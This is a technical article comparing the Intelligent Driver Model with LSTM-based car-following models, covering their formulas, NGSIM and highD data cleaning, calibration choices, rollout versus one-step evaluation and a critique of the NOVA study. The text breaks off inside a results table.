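# Learned and physics-based car-following models compared: neural sequence models and the Intelligent Driver Model on realism and safety

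## What a car-following model does, and the two ways to build one

A car-following model computes how a driver speeds up or brakes behind another vehicle in the same lane. The vehicle in front is the leader, and the one behind it, whose driving the model imitates, is the follower. Researchers have written such models since about 1950, and traffic simulators that track individual vehicles depend on them.

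There are two main ways to build a car-following model. The older way is to write a formula by hand and adjust a few parameters until it fits real driving. The most cited formula is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) of 2000, which has six parameters. The newer way is to train a neural network on recordings of real driving, so that it learns from the data how a driver responds to the car ahead. A common choice is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from earlier moments.

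Traffic engineers use both kinds of model to estimate how well a road will handle more vehicles, or different ones. Carmakers use the same logic in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen time gap behind the vehicle ahead. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) report in *Car-Following Models* that many production vehicles already contain a car-following algorithm. Developers of automated vehicles also need simulated human traffic to test against. In *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) list such testing as a regular use of the IDM, often inside the traffic simulator SUMO.

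These users want different things. Someone who studies individual drivers wants fidelity, so the simulated follower must stay close to what a real driver did, second by second. A road agency may not care about any single driver, but it needs realistic traffic patterns, such as stop-and-go waves that form and spread as they do on real motorways. A cruise control designer wants safety first. One model rarely meets all three needs. *FollowNet* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark in which the neural networks mostly reproduced recorded gaps more closely than the IDM. On most of the datasets, however, they hit the leader in some simulations, while the IDM never did. Avoiding every collision doesn't make the IDM realistic, since real drivers sometimes crash.

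### From acceleration to gap

Most car-following models take three quantities as input: the follower's speed v, the gap s (the bumper-to-bumper distance to the leader) and the approach rate Δv (the follower's speed minus the leader's, positive when the gap is closing). The output is usually an acceleration, negative for braking. Simple mechanics does the rest. Over a short time step Δt, often a tenth of a second, the simulator holds the acceleration constant and computes:

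new speed = v + acceleration × Δt

new position = old position + v × Δt + ½ × acceleration × Δt²

new gap = leader's new position − follower's new position − leader's length

The new speed and gap then go back into the model, which returns the next acceleration, and so on. The leader's motion is an input, taken either from a recording or from another simulated vehicle. In a line of traffic, each follower is also the leader of the vehicle behind it, so the same function can be applied to every follower to simulate a whole motorway. According to the web page *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, any time step below half a second gives essentially the same result for the IDM.

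### How the formulas led to the IDM

The first car-following models were very simple. Reuschel's 1950 model makes speed proportional to the distance ahead, which amounts to keeping a constant time gap. *Transportation Planning and Traffic Flow Models* points out that driving schools teach the same idea as the two-second rule. Pipes's 1953 model, as given in *Modelling vehicle and pedestrian collective dynamics* (Appert-Rolland, Nicolas and colleagues, 2024), makes acceleration proportional to the speed difference between the two vehicles. It has no preferred distance, so a follower travelling at the leader's speed keeps whatever gap it already has, whether one metre or fifty.

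Researchers at General Motors extended this approach in 1958 and 1961. They added a reaction delay and made the response depend on distance and on the follower's own speed. The follower still responded only to a difference in speed, so it would not brake when both cars were moving at the same speed, however close they were. Newell's 1961 model set speed directly from the gap and gave the driver a desired speed on an empty road, but it produced accelerations of around 30 m/s², several times what a car can manage. In Gipps's 1981 model, the follower chose a speed from which it could still stop safely.

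In 1995 Bando and colleagues published the optimal velocity model, in which the follower's speed adjusts toward a target that depends on the gap. *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, the paper by Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing that introduced the IDM, reports that with typical values for the other parameters, this model avoids crashes only if the characteristic time of the adjustment is below 0.9 s. Realistic values, according to the paper, run from 10 s in cities to 40 s on motorways. It attributes the problem to the model ignoring the approach rate, since a driver who looks only at the distance notices a traffic jam too late.

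The IDM puts the desired speed, the preferred gap and the approach rate into one smooth expression:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)))

The first two terms in the square brackets describe driving on an empty road. The follower accelerates from rest at rate a, and its acceleration falls to zero as v nears the desired speed v₀. The last term represents braking and depends on the ratio of the desired gap s* to the actual gap s. The desired gap consists of a standstill distance, a distance that grows with speed, and an extra allowance when the follower is closing in on the car ahead. Because the ratio is squared, halving the actual gap quadruples the braking term.

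The "max" was added later to fix a flaw in the original formula from 2000. Suppose the follower drives at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a leader that is 10 m/s faster. With the parameter values in the table below, the original formula gives a desired gap s* of about −59 m. The model squares this value, which removes the minus sign, so the follower brakes at 2.2 m/s² even though the leader is moving away. With the max, s* is 2 m and the follower accelerates at about 0.6 m/s², as a real driver would.

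Each parameter has a meaning that a driver would recognise. The last column gives values from *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*.

| Parameter | What it means to a driver | Value in the example | Usual or realistic values |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Speed on an empty road | 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 120 km/h for cars, 80 km/h for trucks |
| T | Time gap to the leader in steady traffic | 1.5 s | 0.8 to 2 s, sometimes less |
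| s₀ | Gap at a standstill | 2 m | 2 m |
| a | Acceleration when pulling away from rest | 0.73 m/s² | 0.8 to 2.5 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² | around 2 m/s² |
| δ | How late the driver eases off near v₀ | 4 | 4 |

The values of a, b, δ and s₀ in the example come from the 2000 paper, which set v₀ at 120 km/h and T at 1.6 s. The value of a seems low, since the car takes 45 s to reach 100 km/h. Treiber and colleagues defend it as typical of everyday driving, well below what an engine can do. A low value of a also lets small disturbances grow into traffic waves, an effect modellers often want.

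### A worked example

Suppose a follower drives at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m to a leader driving at the same speed. The approach rate is zero, so s* = 2 + 20 × 1.5 = 32 m, slightly more than the actual gap. The empty-road part is 1 − (20/30)⁴ = 0.80 and the braking part is (32/30)² = 1.14. The acceleration is 0.73 × (0.80 − 1.14), or about −0.25 m/s², so the driver eases off the accelerator a little. If the leader keeps its speed, the follower drops back until the two parts cancel, at a gap of about 35.7 m. This gap is larger than s* because the braking part would be 1 at s*, and it only has to offset 0.80.

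If the leader instead drives at 15 m/s, the gap closes at 5 m/s. The allowance for closing in adds 20 × 5 / (2√(0.73 × 1.67)), or 45 m, which raises s* to 77 m. The braking part rises to 6.6 and the follower brakes at about 4.3 m/s². That is more than twice the "comfortable" b, so b is not an upper limit on braking. It is also far more than the situation strictly requires, since steady braking at 0.42 m/s² would be enough to avoid hitting a leader that holds its speed. After one step of 0.1 s, the follower has slowed to 19.6 m/s, the gap has shrunk to 29.5 m and the braking has eased to 3.7 m/s².

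Some of the parameters have unexpected effects. If b doubles, the follower in this example brakes at 2.7 m/s² instead of 4.3, since a driver who tolerates hard braking can wait longer before doing it. If a doubles, the braking rises to 5.5 m/s², although a is supposed to describe acceleration. So the parameters are easy to interpret, but one cannot always change one behaviour without changing others. Sharma and colleagues also concluded from fitted data that no parameter affects only one driving situation, in a 2019 study cited in the IDM review by Zhou and colleagues.

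The braking term also accounts for the IDM's good safety record. A vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v needs a constant deceleration of v²/(2s) to stop just within the distance s. Leaving out the smaller terms, Treiber and colleagues show that the IDM brakes at the square of that figure divided by b. At 20 m/s and 150 m from the obstacle, the vehicle needs 1.3 m/s² and brakes at 1.1. At 100 m, it needs 2.0 and brakes at 2.4, which brings the required deceleration back down toward b. A driver who brakes late therefore brakes harder than necessary until the situation is under control.

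They call the model collision-free on this basis, though the property depends on the vehicle being physically able to brake as hard as the formula demands. In *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)*, Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues also proved that the equations alone can produce negative speeds, or even speeds that diverge to minus infinity, from certain starting conditions. Simulators usually handle the ordinary case of a negative speed with an extra rule that stops the vehicle and keeps it stationary.

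### A follower learned from recordings

A learned model replaces the formula with a neural network but keeps the same loop. The simplest network takes the current speed, gap and approach rate, passes them through a few layers of weighted sums, and returns an acceleration. Like the IDM, it has no memory, so it gives the same response to the same three inputs whether the leader has been braking for a full second or has just started.

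Recurrent networks can tell those two moments apart because they process a sequence step by step and carry forward a summary of the past. Chen and colleagues' history lists a recurrent car-following model in 2017 and an LSTM in 2018. *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the 2017 model as taking in the gap, the relative speed and the follower's speed and returning the follower's acceleration for the next step. Other groups have tried Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a simulated driver learns by trial and error from a score.

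The LSTM was a response to a training problem. In an ordinary recurrent network the training signal from early steps tends to fade or explode on its way back through a long sequence, so the network learns little from anything but the recent past. An LSTM keeps a separate store of numbers, the cell, and changes it gently. At each time step the network computes three sets of factors between 0 and 1, called gates, from the new input and its own previous output. It also computes a set of candidate values, which is the new information on offer. Then:

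new cell = forget gate × old cell + input gate × candidate values

output = output gate × tanh(new cell)

The forget gate sets how much of the cell's previous contents to keep, from none at 0 to all at 1. The input gate sets how much new information enters, and the output gate sets how much of the cell passes on to the next layer. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. After the last time step, a weighted sum turns the output into an acceleration. The network learns what to store during training, which adjusts all the weights, including those of the gates, until the predictions come close to the recordings.

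*A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairly typical LSTM design as one of its baselines. The input is spacing, relative speed and follower speed at each of the last ten 0.1 s time steps, or thirty numbers covering one second. The network passes these through six LSTM layers of 16 units each and outputs an acceleration. Some designs have a different output. The example LSTM in *Platoon trajectories generation* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) returns the follower's next speed instead.

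The six-layer network is small by current standards but still has roughly 12,000 weights. Each upper layer has about 2,000, because the three gates and the candidate values each need their own connections to 16 inputs and 16 previous outputs. None of these weights corresponds to a time gap or a comfortable deceleration. An engineer who wants a more aggressive IDM driver can lower the time gap T from 1.5 s to 1.0 s and work out the effect on paper. To make the same change to the LSTM, the engineer has to find recordings of more aggressive drivers, retrain the network, and run simulations to see how it behaves.

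A neural network can fit patterns in the recordings that the IDM's formula cannot produce. For example, real drivers respond differently when they accelerate and when they brake, and Lin and colleagues credit an LSTM by Huang and colleagues with reproducing that asymmetry better than the IDM. The same flexibility means that nothing in the network's structure ensures it will brake when the gap gets small. It does so only to the extent that it learned to from the recordings.

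### One-step prediction and rollout

Either kind of model can be run against a recording in two ways, which can lead to very different judgments of the model. In one-step prediction, the model receives the true recorded state at every moment and returns the next acceleration. The tester records the error and discards the prediction. In a rollout, the model receives the true state only at the start. After that, its own accelerations determine the speeds and gaps it receives as input, while the leader follows the recording. Favero and Elefteriadou (2026) used rollouts in *Calibration and Evaluation of Car-Following Models for Autonomous Shuttles*. They started the simulated shuttle with the first recorded position, speed and acceleration, then let each model run to the end of the segment.

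Small errors add up in a rollout. Suppose a model's acceleration is always 0.05 m/s² too high, which hardly shows in a one-step test. If nothing corrected the error, after 20 s the follower would be going 1 m/s too fast and would be 10 m too far forward. The IDM does correct it, because its braking term grows as the gap shrinks. For the follower at 20 m/s in the worked example, the same bias would shorten the steady gap by about 1.4 m and then have no further effect. A learned model may or may not have learned a similar correction. Its errors can also carry it into situations that the recorded drivers seldom met, where it has little training data to guide it.

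Lin and colleagues trained an LSTM follower with true states as input, and its mean squared error in position fell to 0.74. When the same network ran on its own output, its lowest error was 6.7, about nine times as high. With more training, the error on true states kept falling, but the error on its own output stayed roughly level and rose slightly toward the end. In a simulated line of traffic, the first follower stayed close to its recorded path, but errors grew toward the back because each later vehicle followed a leader whose path already contained errors.

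The same problem occurs outside car-following. *A Probabilistic Lateral Motion Prediction Model with Improved Response Fidelity* (2026) proposes a model of a single vehicle's sideways motion and compares it with other models. One of these had less than half the proposed model's one-step error in sideways speed, but when it ran freely over a complete lane change at about 100 km/h, it ended up as much as 35.5 m off to the side. Choosing the version that did best over a hundred steps instead of one reduced this error to 21.7 m, which is still several lanes. The mechanism is the same for a follower in its lane, though the distances would differ.

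For traffic simulation, the rollout is the relevant test because a simulator has no true states to feed the model. One-step errors remain popular because they are quick to compute and easy to train on. A published accuracy figure for a car-following model may come from either test. An analyst can also fit the six parameters or the 12,000 weights to either single steps or whole rollouts.

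## Preparing the data and fitting both models

The recordings limit what either kind of model can learn. For example, an hour of stop-and-go traffic is not enough to estimate a driver's preferred motorway speed with either a formula or a neural network. The analyst therefore first checks which driving situations a recording contains.

### The recordings

Car-following researchers have relied most on NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a programme of the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). Cameras on tall buildings filmed two Californian motorways, and software tracked every vehicle in view. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting, 2008) lists 5,648 vehicles on about 500 m of road in the I-80 set from April 2005, and 6,101 vehicles on 640 m in the US-101 set from June 2005. Each set covers 45 minutes and records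 each vehicle's position ten times per second (10 Hz).

NGSIM's cameras recorded every vehicle, so the data show whole lines of traffic, with both leader and follower. They include very little fast driving, though. Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, classify 97% of the data as congested, with a median speed of 7.7 m/s. At that speed, a car stays in view at the I-80 site for about 65 s. Lane changes interrupt many of these tracks. *A formulation of the relaxation phenomenon for lane changing dynamics* (2019) used a cleaned version of the data with 2,033 usable vehicles, of which 1,101 either changed lanes or had a leader that did.

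The highD set covers German motorways, filmed from the air at 25 Hz. It adds the motorway speeds that NGSIM lacks, but fast cars leave the frame quickly. At 30 m/s, a car would cross a stretch as long as the I-80 site in 17 s. A motorway recording also provides little information about how close a driver stops behind a stationary car.

Waymo and Lyft recorded their datasets with the sensors of automated vehicles in ordinary traffic. The FollowNet benchmark pools both with NGSIM, highD and a fifth dataset. In the Waymo and Lyft data, the analyst has to check whether the follower is the automated vehicle or a human driver. If it is the automated vehicle, the model learns to imitate software. If it is a person behind an automated vehicle, the person may be reacting to an unusual leader.

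An older method puts a radar on one car and records the gap directly. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (Kesting and Treiber, 2008) uses three such recordings from Stuttgart, lasting 250, 400 and 300 s. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (Hou, Kusari and Lin, 2024) uses data from 160 drivers who each drove for two weeks near Ann Arbor. These recordings follow one driver for much longer than a camera can, but the radar detects only the vehicle directly ahead.

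### Cleaning: from positions to accelerations

Cameras measure position, and the analyst has to compute speed and acceleration. The usual formula for acceleration takes three successive positions:

acceleration = (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

At 10 Hz, Δt² is 0.01 s². Suppose a car moves at constant speed and the software places it 10 cm too far forward in a single frame. The second difference of its positions is then wrong by 0.2 m, so the car appears to brake at 20 m/s², whereas emergency braking reaches perhaps 8 m/s². It also appears to accelerate at 10 m/s² in the frames just before and after.

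Thiemann and colleagues derive a standard deviation in acceleration of √6 times the position error divided by Δt², for random errors that are independent from frame to frame. With 10 cm of jitter, this is about 24 m/s². The corresponding error in speed is only 0.7 m/s, so the second differentiation adds most of the error. A higher frame rate increases the error further. At highD's 25 Hz, a position error of 1.6 cm is enough to produce a 20 m/s² spike in acceleration.

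The published NGSIM files show the effect. In an early prototype set, two thirds of the accelerations lay at or beyond ±3 m/s², as if drivers switched between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. In the two later sets the share was about 10%, but the speeds clustered around values about 0.7 m/s apart. Thiemann and colleagues suspect that an earlier processing step caused this. Jitter also distorts distance. The FHWA warns that the total distance a vehicle travels usually comes out too long, with the largest error at low speed.

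Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. Thiemann and colleagues used weights that fall off exponentially with time, over a width of 0.5 s for positions, 1 s for speeds and 4 s for accelerations. They computed speeds and accelerations before smoothing. Smoothing first creates false speeds at the ends of a track, where the averaging window has to shrink and the smoothed positions shift slightly.

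Smoothing also removes real behaviour. If a driver brakes at 4 m/s² for one second, the 4 s filter turns this into a long, gentle slowdown that peaks at about 0.5 m/s². This hardly matters for a study of average traffic, but it removes the examples a network needs to learn emergency braking.

The cleaned data must also be consistent. Treiber and Kesting (2014), in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, keep only the quantity the instrument measured directly and recompute the rest from it, so that the gap always equals the distance between the two vehicles. Radar data require other corrections. The Ann Arbor cars recorded distance only to the nearest metre, so Hou and colleagues calculated it by adding up the wheel speeds. They also started a new episode whenever the radar picked up a different leader.

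How much smoothing is needed depends on the fitting method. Treiber and Kesting found that smoothing over as much as 1 s made almost no difference when they fitted the IDM to gaps in a rollout, because a rollout never uses the recorded accelerations. Smoothing matters more for a model trained to predict those accelerations.

### Splitting: hold out whole vehicles

To test whether a model works on new drivers, the analyst fits it on one part of the data and evaluates it on another. Randomly assigning 80% of rows to training and 20% to testing doesn't work for driving data, because a car's state barely changes in 0.1 s and successive rows are nearly identical. With this split, 96% of test rows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A network with thousands of weights can then score well by memorising those neighbours, without learning anything that carries over to another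 driver. The IDM has too few parameters to memorise rows, so a random split also favours the network in the comparison.

The remedy is to put every row from a given vehicle on the same side of the split. Abassi and colleagues did this, using 80% of their vehicles for training and 20% for testing. For one of their fitted formulas, the errors in consecutive rows had a correlation of 0.934, which they attribute mainly to smoothing. With errors this strongly correlated, their 4.8 million rows contain far less evidence than the same number of independent rows would.

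In NGSIM, different cars may have the same vehicle number. Abassi and colleagues count 3,060 drivers in their pooled data but 2,829 and 2,844 when they label the two sites separately, which suggests that some of the pooled "drivers" are two people. Combining two people this way doesn't leak test data into training, because both end up in the same set, but it makes any statistic about individual drivers unreliable.

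Even a split by vehicle leaves some overlap between the training and test data, because a test vehicle may follow a leader from the training set through the same traffic wave. Holding out a whole recording period is stricter, and holding out a whole site also tests whether the model transfers to another road. Smoothing can also leak information, because an average centred on the present moment includes the next few frames, which neither a driver nor a model in a simulator could have seen.

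### Calibrating the IDM

Calibration means searching for the values of v₀, T, s₀, a and b that bring the formula closest to the recording. Most analysts leave δ at 4. They have to choose what "closest" means, and two common choices are:

one-step fit: minimise the sum of (model acceleration − recorded acceleration)²

rollout fit: minimise the sum of (simulated gap − recorded gap)²

The choice of method changes the fitted driver considerably. Treiber and Kesting applied both methods to a five-minute recording from a German city. In *Calibration of Car-Following Models with Single- and Multi-Step Approaches*, Nippold and Wagner (2012) did something similar for a driver on a Japanese test track, but compared speeds with both methods.

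| Driver | Fitted to | T (s) | s₀ (m) | a (m/s²) | b (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German city, Treiber and Kesting | acceleration, one step | 1.02 | 1.56 | 0.51 | 1.47 |
| Same driver | gap, rollout | 1.27 | 1.44 | 1.46 | 0.63 |
| Test track, Nippold and Wagner | speed, one step | 1.23 | 2.64 | 0.22 | 2.96 |
| Same driver | speed, rollout | 0.82 | 10.72 | 1.52 | 7.09 |

Both one-step fits give a very low value of a. In the IDM, a multiplies the whole expression, so lowering it shrinks every acceleration the model predicts. When the recorded accelerations are noisy, a model that predicts small accelerations makes smaller errors than one that predicts large ones. Treiber and Kesting point out that even a = 0, a driver who never reacts to anything, fits the accelerations reasonably well. In a rollout, the same driver would crash or never move, and the gap error would be large.

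Nippold and Wagner also tested both fitting methods on a follower simulated with the IDM, whose true parameters they knew. For the test-track driver in the table, the true value of a was 1.52; the one-step fit returned 1.44 and the rollout fit 1.58. For another driver, the one-step fit was off by 30% on both s₀ and b, while the rollout fit was off by 17% and 9%. Both methods therefore work tolerably on clean data from a perfect IDM driver, so the sevenfold difference in a for the real driver must come from measurement noise or from behaviour that the IDM doesn't describe. Nippold and Wagner recommend the rollout.

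The rollout should compare gaps rather than speeds, because a simulated follower can match the recorded speed perfectly while driving 10 m too far back. Kesting and Treiber point out that matching the gap over time forces the speed to match too. Fitting to speeds may explain the implausible standstill distance of 10.7 m in the table. Punzo and Montanino (2016), in *Speed or spacing?*, prove more generally that a quantity that accumulates over time retains information about when the model went wrong. If the follower drives 1 m/s too fast for five seconds and then returns to the recorded speed, the gap stays 5 m too short until the model corrects it.

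Squared gap errors give most weight to large gaps. An error of 5 m is serious at a gap of 5 m and trivial at 100 m, so some analysts divide by the recorded gap or compare logarithms. These adjustments made little difference to the IDM for the German city driver. In *About calibration of car-following dynamics of automated and human-driven vehicles*, Punzo, Zheng and Montanino (2021) found confusion and even contradictions in how researchers set up the calibration problem. They tested all the error measures in the field's literature on four datasets and published a guideline with code.

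The choice of search method matters far less than the choice of error measure. *A Bayesian Programming Approach to Car-following Model Calibration and Validation* (2023) cites a speculation that genetic algorithms are the most common tool. A genetic algorithm scores many random parameter sets, combines the good ones into new sets, changes some values at random, and repeats until the best score stops improving. A gradient method starts from one set and adjusts it step by step to reduce the error. It is faster but can get stuck if the error has several low points. For the IDM, Treiber and Kesting found a single smooth minimum whenever the data covered enough situations, and their gradient method needed about 20 milliseconds for 3,000 data points. It found a = 1.46 and b = 0.63, close to the 1.52 and 0.61 that Kesting and Treiber's genetic algorithm had found on what appears to be the same recording.

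Fitting the IDM separately to each driver captures real differences between drivers. Kesting and Treiber's third driver had a gap error of 13% with that driver's own parameters and 41% with the first driver's. But a single driver's behavior also varies. The third driver stopped at three red lights with gaps of 1.39, 1.42 and 1.64 m, which no single value of the minimum gap s₀ can reproduce. Individual fits also complicate the comparison with a network, because a vehicle held out for testing has no parameters of its own. The analyst can use one shared set of parameters, or fit the first part of each test drive and test the model on the rest. A hierarchical model is a compromise in which each driver gets individual parameters, but the fit moves them toward the group average when that driver has little data. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022) reports promising results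 from earlier work of this kind.

A short recording is enough to fit the Intelligent Driver Model if it contains the right driving situations. Treiber and Kesting fitted all five parameters to 52 s of one NGSIM vehicle on a city street, because the vehicle accelerated freely, cruised, approached a standing car, followed and stopped in that time. When they removed the first 16 s, they could find only lower limits for the desired speed v₀ and the maximum acceleration a. A longer recording without free driving did no better. In one radar recording the traffic was always dense, and the best fit put v₀ at about 1,000 km/h and the comfortable deceleration b at 6.9 m/s². The driver never came near the desired speed, so any high value of v₀ fitted equally well. Treiber and Kesting advise fixing such parameters at a harmless value, for instance v₀ at twice the highest recorded speed, which barely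 changes the other parameters.

Sampling more often doesn't make up for situations missing from the data. Fitting to one row per second gave almost the same parameters as fitting to ten rows per second, with about the same uncertainty.

Kesting and Treiber found that in dense traffic the gap error rose clearly when they moved T, s₀ or a away from its best value, while changing v₀ or b had much less effect. On an open motorway, v₀ would matter more.

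### What went wrong in the NOVA study

Abassi and colleagues wanted to discover a car-following formula automatically. Their program tried more than 10,000 expressions on NGSIM data and kept those that best predicted acceleration. For comparison they calibrated the IDM on the same data, and it did remarkably badly, with an R² of −68%. R² compares a model's squared errors with those of a constant guess, the average acceleration. A perfect model scores 100%, the constant guess scores zero, and a negative score means the model did worse than the guess. (The error and spread they report actually imply about −84%. On a second version of the data they report −97%.)

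Three of the five parameters also ended at the limits of their permitted ranges: v₀ at 40 m/s, s₀ at 0.5 m and b at 6 m/s². Abassi and colleagues conclude that the IDM's formula does not match how these people drove, but the way they set up the test could also explain the results.

The model had to predict the smoothed acceleration 0.8 s later, not the current acceleration. The IDM describes a response to the present state, so even a perfect version would give the acceleration 0.8 s too early. If a driver speeds up and slows down in a regular 10 s cycle, a model that predicts the current acceleration exactly gets an R² of 75% when scored against the acceleration 0.8 s later. With a 5 s cycle it gets 7%, and with a 4 s cycle −38%. Such a model can reduce its error only by responding less, and the fitted a was indeed just 0.57 m/s², similar to the one-step values in the table.

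They also removed every row with acceleration between −0.2 and 0.2 m/s², arguing that any model can predict steady driving. This probably didn't hurt the R², since steady rows add errors but almost no variance to explain. But it removed standing traffic, the best evidence for s₀, and steady following, the best evidence for T. The remaining data were almost all from congested traffic, so they could not determine v₀ either. Fitting to the dense radar recording had pushed v₀ and b to extremes in the same way. Parameters at their limits therefore suggest that the data lack some driving situations at least as much as they suggest that the formula is wrong.

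Very small gaps may explain why the score fell so far below zero. The study kept all gaps between 0 and 100 m. With the fitted parameters, a follower driving at 7.7 m/s, 2 m behind a leader at the same speed, would brake at about 12.5 m/s². A few thousand such rows could dominate the squared error.

The delay cannot be the whole story, though. The Krauss model, an older formula based on safe speeds, scored 24% on the same target, and the program's own two-term formula reached 29%. In the notation used here that formula is:

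acceleration = −0.468 − 1.266 tanh(Δv) + 0.194 s/v

In this model, drivers mostly match the leader's speed, and their response levels off when the speed difference is large. This is a plausible description of congested driving, but a car controlled by the model could never brake harder than about 1.7 m/s², which is an obvious weakness.

When Abassi and colleagues ran 30 s rollouts with this formula, the simulated follower hit the leader in 3.5% of runs. Adding a term for time to collision raised the R² on unseen vehicles from 28.6% to 30.9%, but it also raised the collision rate to 44.5%. They attribute this to the delayed target. As printed, the added term increases acceleration by about 1.7 m/s² when the follower is half a second from impact. Perhaps the recorded drivers who came that close had finished braking 0.8 s later, and the formula was fitted to their release of the brake.

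With these parameters, the IDM almost never collided, but its speed was off by 9.2 m/s after 30 s, compared with 5.5 m/s for the two-term formula. The study did not include an IDM calibrated on gaps, so how one would have performed is unknown.

### Training an LSTM

The same question about the target applies to an LSTM. An analyst who fits the IDM and gets a desired speed of 1,000 km/h can infer that the data lack free driving, but an LSTM trained on the same data has no comparable parameter to check.

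**Inputs.** Speed, gap and approach rate are the usual minimum inputs. Adil (2020), in *Analysis and Development of Car-Following models using xFCD*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, tested which inputs an LSTM relied on by scrambling them one at a time and measuring how much the predictions worsened. The follower's own acceleration was among the most important, together with speed, relative speed and gap. But in smoothed data the next acceleration is nearly the same as the last, so the network can score well by copying the last value and using little information about the leader. In a rollout it would be copying its own previous output. An analyst who includes acceleration should also train a version without it and compare the two in rollouts.

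All inputs need rescaling to similar ranges, and the averages for this should come from the training vehicles only.

**Length of history.** Adil trained the network with several lengths of history and concluded that the driver's memory is important. A longer history may help mainly by showing how the leader has been behaving, rather than by accounting for the driver's reaction time. When Kesting and Treiber added a reaction delay to the IDM, the fit did not improve, perhaps because drivers anticipate. A longer history also uses up data, since a network that needs 5 s of history before its first prediction loses almost a third of a 17 s motorway track, though only a small part of a one-minute NGSIM track.

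Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss. The simplest loss is the squared error in the next acceleration. Each sample can then be processed separately, which makes training fast, but the network is trained only on states that a real driver produced. The alternative is to let the network drive for, say, 10 s during training and use the squared error in the gap over that time. The equations that turn acceleration into speed and gap are simple enough for the training signal to pass back through them.

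The constant error of 0.05 m/s² discussed earlier adds only 0.0025 to the one-step loss, which is negligible beside ordinary noise. After 10 s of uncorrected rollout, the same error adds 6.25 to the squared gap error, so the rollout loss rewards the network for correcting its own drift.

Rollout training is slower because each step has to wait for the one before. Early on, the untrained network may also make the simulated car drive through the leader, a situation that the recordings don't contain. One practical solution is to begin with one-step training and then switch to rollouts of increasing length. An analyst who uses only the one-step loss can still set aside a third group of vehicles, run rollouts on them during training and keep the version with the smallest gap error. This check is useful because the one-step error can keep falling after the rollouts have stopped improving.

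Most rows show ordinary following, so a network has few examples of rare situations to learn from. Giving rare rows more weight can backfire. When Abassi and colleagues weighted rows by rarity in a simpler regression, some free-driving rows counted up to 776 times, and the R² on unseen vehicles fell slightly, from 4.1% to 3.8%. The test vehicles were also mostly in congestion, so that score could hardly have reflected better free driving. Recording more of the rare situations is safer than giving more weight to the few available examples.

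For a fair comparison, the analyst needs to fit both models to data from the same vehicles and to the same target. If the analyst calibrates the IDM on gaps over a rollout and trains the LSTM on the next acceleration, a difference in their gap errors may come more from the fitting than from the models.

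## Measuring how closely each model reproduces recorded driving

The analyst runs the calibrated IDM and the trained network on vehicles excluded from both calibration and training. Studies report the resulting errors in acceleration, speed, position or gap. In a rollout behind a recorded leader, the position and gap errors are the same size because the leader's position comes from the recording.

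Most studies square the errors and average them, which gives the mean squared error (MSE). Many then take the square root (RMSE) to return to the original units, so a position MSE of 44 m² becomes an RMSE of 6.6 m. Because squaring gives large errors more weight, a model that is usually close but occasionally far off can score worse than one whose errors are always moderate.

### Why the scores can disagree

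The simulator adds up acceleration errors twice, first into speed and then into distance, so their effect on position depends on their pattern as well as their size. The earlier model that always accelerates 0.05 m/s² too hard would put the follower ½ × 0.05 × 15² = 5.6 m too far forward after 15 s if nothing corrected it.

Suppose another model has no bias but makes a new, independent random error every 0.1 s, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². Its acceleration error is ten times the biased model's. But these errors mostly cancel, so its position would typically be off by about 5.3 m after 15 s, slightly less than the biased model's.

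The IDM corrects most of this drift because it reacts to the gap. In the earlier example, the same bias would move the follower, travelling at 20 m/s, about 1 m off in 15 s instead of 5.6 m.

The same mechanism can also create errors, because the IDM corrects toward its own equilibrium gap, which was 35.7 m in the worked example. If the real driver kept a 25 m gap, the simulated follower would start at 25 m and then drop back. Once it settled, its acceleration would match the driver's almost perfectly, but its gap would remain more than 10 m too long.

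Favero and Elefteriadou's shuttle study, which compared the IDM and another formula with eight learned models, is an example of such disagreement. The IDM had low acceleration errors but oscillated in the rollouts and ranked near the bottom overall. The LSTM kept its position stable but not its acceleration or speed. XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, did best overall, closely followed by a plain feedforward network.

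Favero and Elefteriadou ranked the models overall by averaging how far each one lay above or below the tested models' average on each metric, so adding or removing a model can change the scores of all the others. They also calibrated the IDM on one-step acceleration, which helps explain why it did well on that measure and badly on others. Their models used a time step of 1 s, twice the longest step at which the IDM gives reliably similar results, so the step may have caused some of the oscillation.

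One-step scores can also flatter LSTMs in particular, as Abassi and colleagues warn, because of the similarity between successive rows of smoothed data.

### The driving-regime study

In their 2025 study of driving regimes, Zhou and colleagues, whose six-layer LSTM was described earlier, used 15 minutes of corrected NGSIM data from a 400 m stretch of I-80. They trained and validated their networks on 856 vehicle pairs from lanes 2 to 4 and tested them on 185 pairs from lane 5. This keeps the test vehicles out of the training data, although both groups drove through the same rush hour.

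The study calibrated the IDM with a genetic algorithm and compared it with three recurrent networks of equal size. One was a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. The study's own model was an LSTM that also received the follower's driving regime, which is one of six labels, such as accelerating behind a leader, braking, following at a steady speed or standing still.

| Model | Acceleration MSE | Speed MSE | Position MSE (m²) | Position RMSE (m) |
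|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.903 | 1.325 | 44.05 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.861 | 0.893 | 27.81 | 5.3 |
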